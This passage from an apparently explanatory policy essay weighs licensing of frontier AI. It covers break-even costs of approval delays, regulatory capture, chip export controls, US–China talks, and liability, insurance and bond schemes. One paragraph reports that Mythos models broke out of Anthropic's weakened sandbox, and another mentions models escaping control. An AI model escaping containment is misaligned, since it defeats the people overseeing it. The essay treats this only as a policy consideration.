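Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. With their numbers, the formula gives about 78% adoption after 40 years at 2.6% growth and 30% at 3.8%.

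These dates aren't reliable forecasts, because the 20% figure comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the damage figures are assumptions. The model also concerns how widely an economy uses AI, not whether a regulator should approve a particular system. It is more useful for showing that irreversible damage justifies waiting even if people don't mind taking risks. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or temporarily keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm.

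### When is a six-month delay worth it?

Suppose a new model would bring $40 billion a year in economic benefits and save 2,000 lives a year. If each life counts as $10 million, the total benefit is $60 billion a year, and a six-month delay costs $30 billion. The delay is worth it if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > $30 billion

If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the loss is $100 trillion. The delay then breaks even if it reduces the risk by $30 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.03 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 0.10% to 0.06% would justify the delay, but reducing it only to 0.08% would not.

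| Deaths in a catastrophe | Loss | Reduction needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 30 percentage points |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.3 percentage points |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | About 1 in 2.7 million |

The size of the worst plausible disaster matters far more here than the model's exact benefit, because the possible losses differ by a factor of 800,000, while doubling the benefit only doubles the reduction needed. But if the delay also held up every later model by six months, it could cost many times more than $30 billion.

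A delay reduces the risk only if someone learns or fixes something during it. The developer with 12 disputed answers could run the missing retraining test. Suppose its model has a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and the test would catch half of such models. Waiting for the test would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, more than three times the break-even point.

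### Could a strict gate make people less safe?

Permission rules can delay protective tools as well as dangerous ones. If criminals already have a model that finds software flaws, a rule that stops hospitals and banks from using a better one helps the criminals. In the last example, suppose the six-month delay also increased the risk of a similar catastrophe from an outside attack by 0.08 percentage points. The net reduction in risk would then be only 0.02 points, too little to justify the delay.

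Supporters of strict approval can reply that immediate general release helps attackers too. A regulator could let vetted defenders use the model first, as in a staged release. That answers most of the objection if the regulator can approve narrow access in days or weeks, but not if hospitals have to wait as long as everyone else.

Critics also argue that people discover many harms only by using a technology. Gans (2024), who also models AI adoption with uncertain harms, finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the number of sectors using a technology doesn't affect how fast people learn about its danger, but acknowledge that learning from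 use could justify trying it in a few sectors first. METR's review of Opus 4.6 is a real example of such learning, since it relied partly on months of public use.

People find problems with a model by using it. That is a good reason to give some people access before the evidence of its safety is perfect, but a few thousand users can reveal many of the common problems, so it is a poor reason to release the model to everyone. Wider use would reveal rarer problems, but if one of them caused a pandemic, people would learn about it too late to prevent the harm.

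Finally, delaying a new model can keep people on an older and less safe one. Mythos 5.2 broke out of Anthropic's weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. If a regulator had held back the newer model for six months while the older one stayed in use, the delay might have increased the risk of an escape. The newer model may be more dangerous in other ways, so it should not get automatic approval. But the regulator should compare it with what customers would otherwise use, and could require the developer to withdraw the older model as a condition of approval.

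## Would licensing protect the largest AI companies from competition?

Critics of licensing make two claims about competition. The first is that compliance costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company, so the startup pays a far larger share of its income and may never enter the market. The second is that regulated companies end up steering the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. Either can happen without the other, since even an honest regulator might charge fees that only the largest companies can afford, and a captured one might license every applicant without checking any of them.

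US state laws largely spare smaller companies the cost of compliance by exempting those with lower revenues, but an actual licence would cost much more than complying with these laws. As for regulatory capture, large developers so far seem to have pushed for weak rules more than for rules that would shut out rivals.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry would often rather control who may enter its market than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler pointed out that the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer had reduced the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

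Regulation can also protect one industry from another. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler found that states with shorter rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways most, set stricter weight limits. AI could threaten many industries at once. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the groups whose interests it may challenge. If these groups captured a licensing agency, it would probably be too strict rather than too lenient.

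Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, as an essay in ProMarket points out. Most of his examples also concern prices and market entry rather than safety. Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug approval appears in the previous section, prefers a milder version. He thinks rules that improve health or safety overall can still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug approval is expensive for small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

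### The 2023 case against licensing AI

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against one in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that criminals would ignore the requirement, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. But training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for less than $1 million. On this argument, licensing would work for a few years at most.

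A handful of licensed companies would have the market for the best models to themselves. If thousands of apps ran on one model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and every employer using it might reject the same job applicant. The companies would also gain influence over what people may say to chatbots and which opinions they hear back. In policy debates, the companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and test advanced models instead.

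A licensing requirement that can't be enforced is unlikely to be a serious barrier to competition, unless it stops law-abiding startups but not criminals. That is plausible for a model that costs $1 million to train, but much less plausible for one that costs $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible.

The harm to open models is harder to avoid. Users can remove a published model's safeguards, so open developers would have much more trouble meeting the same standard of proof than companies that sell access to closed models. That difference is justified if published weights are more dangerous. But closed developers would benefit from it either way, so regulators should be wary when those companies ask for strict rules on open models.

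### Who would pay, and when?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies have to meet the main duties in California's SB 53. The table compares the thresholds in several laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Which developers have the main duties | When a growing company meets the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year | The year after its revenue passes $500 million |
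| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The same, with 90 days to hire an auditor (audits start in 2028) |
| FRONTIER Act | For outside verification, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Once it passes both figures |
| Romney's bill; Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue | With its first such model |

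A frontier developer in Illinois that passes $500 million in revenue during 2029 would have to hire an auditor in early 2030. A basic audit, estimated earlier at $300,000–600,000, would cost about 0.1% of its revenue. The same audit would cost a company with $5 million in revenue around 10%, but the law doesn't require such a company to have one. Smaller developers of frontier models mainly have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

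Shaw Local reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, still objected to the audits as an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More convincingly, Kudon expected $500 million to become a modest sum as the industry grows, and he worried that small companies could count as frontier developers if they adapt someone else's large model. Legislators could address both concerns by raising the threshold regularly and counting only the computation a company adds itself.

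The computing threshold will cover more models over time. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations now, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Published estimates of compliance costs are poor. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* suggests that the RAISE Act would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. The figures came from asking leading language models to read the law and estimate the hours. An earlier AEI article, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". But even if the true figure were ten times higher, a company with $500 million in revenue could afford it.

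A licence could cost far more than disclosure, mainly because of delay. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A $4 million application fee would add only about 3% to that. But a three-month review would cost a startup $60 million if it spent $20 million a month on staff and computing and had no other product to sell. A large competitor awaiting a similar review could keep selling its previous model. Quick permission for a limited release would help the startup more than a lower fee.

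Exempting small companies from a licence altogether would be risky, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under a $500 million revenue threshold, a company like that could build an extremely capable model and still count as small.

### What have large developers lobbied for?

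OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic also objected at first, but after amendments it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year later Anthropic backed SB 53, a much lighter bill, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic testified for Illinois's SB 315, and Anthropic was among those who recommended changes to it. Amendments delayed the main duties until 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability, but Shaw Local does not report who asked for which change.

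Anthropic then drafted its own federal bill. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

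Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the wording. He noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't constrain the states. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" Anthropic had said should come first. He has a point, since the draft would require the government to convince a judge before it could stop a model.

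Interviews from early 2024 fit this pattern. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and nonprofits. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked what industry wanted and showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards particular risks or promoting a company's own safety policy as a template. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and companies withholding or selecting information came up in nine.

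Most of these experts feared regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed its effect on competition, and two doubted that the companies were aiming to create barriers to entry. One thought such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other reason for doubt was that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, which is no longer true of the leading companies. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, and no US regulation of general-purpose AI was yet in force.

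In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted ways of influencing regulation into 27 types and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. These are arguments for less regulation, not for licences that keep rivals out. They call regulatory capture an emergency, but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

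### What does lobbying show about motive?

Lobbying records cannot show why a company supports a law. It may care about safety, or it may want one national rule instead of fifty state rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors bear the same costs. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, so complying probably cost it little extra. Opposition is just as ambiguous, because a company can oppose a bill for being badly written or for being too effective.

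The record counts against the theory that large developers want strict licensing to shut out competitors. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on any newcomer that trained a frontier model, yet most of the leading companies fought it. By 2025 Altman had turned against the licensing he once called for. A company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would probably have kept asking for it.

A law that matches what a company wanted does not prove regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues require both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not by itself establish either. Reed (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* that critics at the signing of SB 315 said it was what leading AI companies wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic did want it, which is a reason to read the law closely but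 not to reject it.

### Safeguards against capture

Companies have even more control under voluntary arrangements than they would under licensing. They write their own safety policies, decide which results to publish and choose most of their evaluators. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that these policies were already setting the agenda for future laws. Licensing would at least require an official to make a decision and take responsibility for it. But an agency captured by the industry could do extra harm by giving a dangerous model official approval.

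An agency could protect small companies by charging them less for a licence while holding them to the same standard of proof. The FDA, for example, can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. A regulator could also run expensive tests for small applicants at public computing facilities. If small companies don't get such help, larger ones might lobby for tests that only they can afford, such as ones that need thousands of hours of expert work, and present them as safety measures.

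Public funding would make the agency less dependent on the companies it judges. Wei and colleagues recommend it for auditors and university researchers too, since many academics rely on companies for money or computing power.

Limits on moving between the agency and industry address a different problem. Two of the experts cited Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act, which would have helped Mistral. Mistral was then a small startup, so small companies also try to shape the rules in their favor. An agency could bar reviewers from working for any company whose application they had judged in the past two years. A longer or broader ban would make it even harder to hire experts.

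Open comment lets outsiders challenge what companies tell the regulator, but some scholars fear that companies can use it to overwhelm officials with technical material. To test this, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. But it did not measure how officials used the comments, and private meetings leave no such record. Comments would work better on general standards than on individual applications, which contain secrets.

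Rights of appeal protect a small applicant from an agency that favours its larger rivals. American law may already require some of this protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because such an interest brings a right to fair procedure. However, appeals are most useful to companies that can afford long lawsuits. If only applicants can appeal, the agency will also face lawsuits for refusing models but never for approving them, which pushes it towards leniency. A legislature could correct this by appointing a public advocate with access to the confidential evidence and the right to appeal against approvals.

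## How far can one country's requirement reach?

A country can demand evidence of safety from companies based there, wherever they operate, and from anyone who wants to sell there. It has little control over a foreign company that trains a model in its own country and publishes the weights. The US could apply affirmative safety to most of the leading developers because they are based there, while the European Union would have to rely mainly on developers wanting to sell in its market.

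Companies can avoid a strict rule by moving an activity somewhere with weaker rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Suppose the US refuses to approve the model with 12 disputed answers about biological weapons. The developer might train the next version abroad, release the model elsewhere first, or use it only internally. It might also publish the rejected model's weights from another country, copy its abilities into a smaller model, or build a model just small enough to escape the rule.

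### Training abroad

The simplest response to companies training abroad is a law that covers a company's training runs anywhere in the world. A company could move its headquarters to avoid the law, but that is hard for a large developer whose staff and investors are mostly American, and easier for a startup.

A government can also control the chips. The US already does this in foreign data centres, though to hold back China, not to enforce safety rules. A rule issued in November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre that later starts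 serving such a company. A Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by paying an intermediary to train its model, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a model with 10^26 operations on that many chips would take more than ten years.

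A safety law could use the same method by allowing American chips only in data centres that check for a training permit. The November rule requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but it exempts American companies that file monthly reports and doesn't make data centres check for a training permit. An American developer could still train in those countries to avoid needing an American permit.

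Chip controls are also incomplete. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the US bars from export to China. China also makes its own chips, which an American supplier rule does not cover.

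### Releasing elsewhere first, or not at all

The government of the country where an AI company is based can forbid it to release an unapproved model in any country. A government whose country has only the company's customers can block local sales, but this protects its people less than blocking a dangerous drug would. The US largely escaped the thalidomide disaster by keeping the drug off its market, but keeping an AI model off the US market would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad used the model to start.

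A country can't block the sale of a model that a company only uses internally. The country where the company or its servers are located can still regulate the model. Another country could bar the company from selling any of its products there until it supplied evidence about its internal models too, but officials would struggle to check that evidence without access to offices and data centres abroad.

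### Small, copied and published models

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below the usual American one, so a developer could avoid some American laws by stopping there. It could also split a large training run between several cloud companies. Regulators could notice the splitting more easily if they required those companies to identify their customers and report large runs. These requirements wouldn't help if the developer had found a way to train an equally capable model with less computation.

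Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The developer sends the large model many prompts, collects its answers, and uses them as training examples. The small model can gain some of the same abilities with far less computation. A law can cover a developer's own distilled models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered those that cost more than $5 million to train.

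Competitors can also distil a model they can only use through the internet. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Developers can check who their customers are and block suspicious accounts, but they can't take back answers a competitor has already collected.

Published model weights are the hardest to control. The home government can act before publication, but afterwards anyone can download a copy. Another government could order hosting platforms to remove the file, or ban imported products and services that use the model. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models. A ban might stop banks and hospitals from using them, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy. Officials would also find it hard to tell which model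 a foreign company had used to write its software.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere because making two versions of a product would cost more. This is called the Brussels effect, after the many EU rules that have spread this way. Governments elsewhere may also copy the rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected both to happen with parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

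They list five conditions that make it more likely that companies will sell the EU version elsewhere:

- The market is large, and the companies in it sell internationally.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules.
- Its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce them well.
- Customers don't buy much less when the rules raise prices or reduce quality.
- Separate versions are expensive to make.

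The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, but European rules on metals did not, since most metal companies sell within one region. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the AI market at 15% or more.

In a simplified form of their model, a company sells the EU version everywhere if

R_E − V_E > R_S − V_S − D

Suppose a company could sell its EU version in other countries or make a separate version for them. Outside the EU, the EU version would earn $9.8 billion (R_E) and cost $100 million to keep compliant (V_E), leaving $9.7 billion. A separate version would earn $10 billion (R_S) with no compliance cost (V_S = 0), but maintaining two versions would cost $500 million (D), leaving $9.5 billion. The company would therefore sell the EU version everywhere.

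A requirement to wait for approval changes this result. If the EU took three months to review the model, delaying the launch everywhere could cost the company about $2.5 billion in sales. Launching elsewhere first would cost almost nothing extra, because the company could sell the same model in both places. So an EU approval rule would probably not delay releases in other countries, but if the review uncovered a flaw, the company might fix the model for everyone.

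Actual launches fit this pattern. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after privacy regulators raised questions. In September 2026 Apple launched a new AI version of Siri, but not in the EU or China. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that Apple has not given its exact reasons for the EU delay, so the case is poor evidence about the AI Act. A company may also change its product for one region. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to its use of their data.

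The EU can still put considerable pressure on a company that wants to stay in its market. A developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue, 15% of it from the EU, would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but would lose $7.5 billion a year if it left. The threat of these losses might persuade it to share test results, but would be less likely to persuade it to give up a model that earned much more elsewhere.

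### Certifying countries instead of companies

Several countries could exert more pressure together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country would keep its own regulator, and the organization would check whether the country's laws met shared minimum standards and whether the country enforced them.

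The idea comes from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee aviation safety, and the US can bar airlines from a country that falls short of its standards. For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

A country without these trade restrictions in its laws could lose its own certification. Sanctions usually require governments to agree to punish someone, and each would prefer to let the others bear the cost. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues warn that this could also make the system fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow.

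The standards could require each country to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and big data centres. Small countries could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them. In their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major countries.

If countries were certified, foreign inspectors would not need to enter American or Chinese laboratories, where they might learn trade secrets. But customs officers can't tell from a car which AI model helped design it. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could build AI for its army that it forbids companies to build. The major powers shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but the US and China are competing to lead in AI.

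### Would a strict country only lose its lead?

Opponents of strict rules argue that if the US holds back its developers, China will build the same models with fewer precautions. The size of this risk depends partly on how far ahead the US is.

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of many tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The next two open models in Xiaomi's comparison were also Chinese, so the Chinese lag and the open-model lag may now be similar, but the scores don't measure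 either lag in months.

If the US lead is still about seven months, a three-month review would cut its lead in released models to about four. Later reviews would not shrink the lead further if developers could keep working on the next model during each review. But if they had to stop all training each time, three reviews would take nine months, more than the whole lead. A country worried about competition should therefore keep reviews short and let other work continue where that is safe.

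A delay in release also matters less than the argument suggests. The government could still use the model for defence, and competitors would have to wait longer to distil it. Being first also doesn't protect a country if its own model escapes control.

The argument is stronger against a permanent refusal meant to prevent misuse. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model seven months later, terrorists would get the same help then. Seven months might give hospitals time to repair their software, but it wouldn't be enough to prepare for every new biological weapon. Refusal would do more to reduce the risk that this particular model escapes, although a foreign model could escape too.

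### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition can weaken a burden that one company accepts alone. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

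Miotti warned in 2023 that these policies let a company break its own limits if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk, and left that judgment to the company alone. The new version made this weakness much more important because the leading developers often release models within weeks of each other.

This is only one company, and it may have had other commercial reasons for the change. But the example supports replacing voluntary promises with law. An American law would bind Anthropic and its closest competitors, including OpenAI and Google, so none of the three would fall behind the others by waiting. They would still face competition from abroad, which the bill by Sanders and Casar would try to reduce by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

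### Talks between the US and China

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the White House's statement called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government's called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

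US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

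None of this requires developers in either country to show that their models are safe. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same summit that the US would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he also promotes open models, which are the hardest for any national rule to control.

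Sharing test methods could still be useful, because neither government would have to trust the other's decisions. If both used the same test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, each could run it on the other's published models. Neither could test the other's unreleased models, so an agreement to withhold them would need inspections or some other way to check compliance, which the two governments have not announced.

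## Can insurance, bonds and liability shift the burden instead?

A government could let developers release models without permission and make them pay for any harm that results. That could work fairly well for accidents that a company or its insurers can afford, but it works badly for the largest disasters because nobody could pay for them.

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every sensible precaution. The developer with 12 disputed answers about biological weapons could release its model straight away, but it would owe damages if those answers later helped someone make a weapon. Under compulsory insurance, it would have to find an insurer willing to cover that risk before release, and an insurer that found the evidence unclear would charge more or refuse. A bond is money the developer deposits before release, loses if the model causes harm,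 and gets back after showing that the model is safe. A minimum capital rule lets a company operate only if it owns enough to pay for the damage it might do.

### Why liability alone falls short

A company cannot pay out more than it has, which weakens its incentive to be careful. The legal economist Steven Shavell modeled this effect in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). If an accident has probability p and would cause a loss L, society's expected loss is p × L. But a company with assets A expects to lose only p × min(A, L), where min(A, L) is the smaller of A and L.

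Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion in harm and the company responsible has $100 billion in assets. A $500 million precaution would lower the probability of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth $1 billion to society (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the company ought to take it. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so the precaution saves it only $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion), and a company that cares only about money will skip it. The company would need $500 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to the model and suing successfully, the $100 million saving would fall to $50 million.

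The figure for assets is realistic. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. Shareholders could lose that value too, so they may want more care than the example suggests. But value lost in a share price collapse can't compensate victims, and a catastrophe that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion at the value per life used earlier.

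In Shavell's model, using regulation and liability together is usually best. The regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Liability pushes the most dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims seldom sue, liability adds nothing.

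Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, liability does better on knowledge and cost, since developers know more about the risk than regulators do and courts act only after an accident. Regulation does better on the other two, since the loss could be more than a developer can pay and victims would find it hard to trace a weapon back to a chatbot's answers.

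### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Insurance can restore the missing incentive. Suppose the company in the example had to insure the full $1 trillion, and the insurer could see whether it took the precaution. A fair premium would fall by $1 billion if it did, so the company would spend the $500 million. If the insurer couldn't see the precaution, taking it wouldn't lower the company's premium.

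In that second case, compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum capital rule because an insured company has less of its own money at stake, according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). Capital rules, however, shut out companies that would do more good than harm but lack the money, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible loss. A minimum of $500 billion, which would make the precaution worthwhile in the example, would exclude every AI startup.

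### How the US insures nuclear accidents

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor owners to carry insurance, and has limited what they owe after an accident. Each site must have $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Congress would decide whether victims got anything beyond that. In return for the limit, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

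The largest payout so far, about $71 million after Three Mile Island, came entirely from private insurance. But the Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, while the American liability limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be about $48 billion. Victims might also wait a long time, since owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. Critics call the limit a subsidy for nuclear power. Supporters reply that victims get their money more quickly and surely than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

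In 1957 private insurers had almost no reactor accidents to learn from, and they offered only $60 million of cover per reactor. The US government promised another $500 million. AI developers could pool their liability as reactor operators do, but there are far fewer developers than reactors. If eight companies shared a $16 billion pool, each would owe up to $2 billion, which the largest could afford. For a $1 trillion loss, each would owe $125 billion.

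Price-Anderson is also a poor precedent for replacing permission with insurance, because reactor owners have always needed a licence as well.

### Bonds

In a 1990 paper in *Ecological Economics*, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed bonds for projects that might do serious but uncertain environmental damage. A company would deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage its project could do. It would get the money back, with some interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. Until then, the company would bear the cost of the uncertainty instead of the public.

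Suppose the developer with the 12 disputed answers had to deposit $10 billion, and could earn 3 percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. The bond would cost it $300 million a year, so it would want to run the missing retraining test quickly. But $10 billion is far less than the worst plausible loss from a biological weapon. A $1 trillion bond would cost $30 billion a year, and no developer could raise the deposit, so the rule would amount to a ban. The government would also need experts to decide how bad the worst case was and whether the evidence justified returning the money. Those experts would face the same questions as a regulator judging a safety case.

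Coal mining shows what happens when bonds are too small or are only promises to pay. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before getting a mining permit. The bond should cover the government's cost of restoring the land if the company doesn't, and the company gets it back in stages as it refills and replants the pits. Some states let financially strong companies promise to pay instead. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of these promises outstanding. All three recovered and provided better security. ERP Environmental Fund, a smaller company with more than 100 permits in West Virginia, ran out of money in 2020, and state officials warned that its mines could overwhelm the fund for cleaning up abandoned sites.

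The Summitville gold mine in Colorado was covered by a bond of only a few million dollars. Its owner went bankrupt in 1992, leaving polluted water that has cost more than $150 million to clean up, mostly at public expense. Officials had based the bond on the cost of restoring the land rather than the worst damage the mine could do, which is the mistake Costanza and Perrings wanted to prevent.

### Proposals for AI

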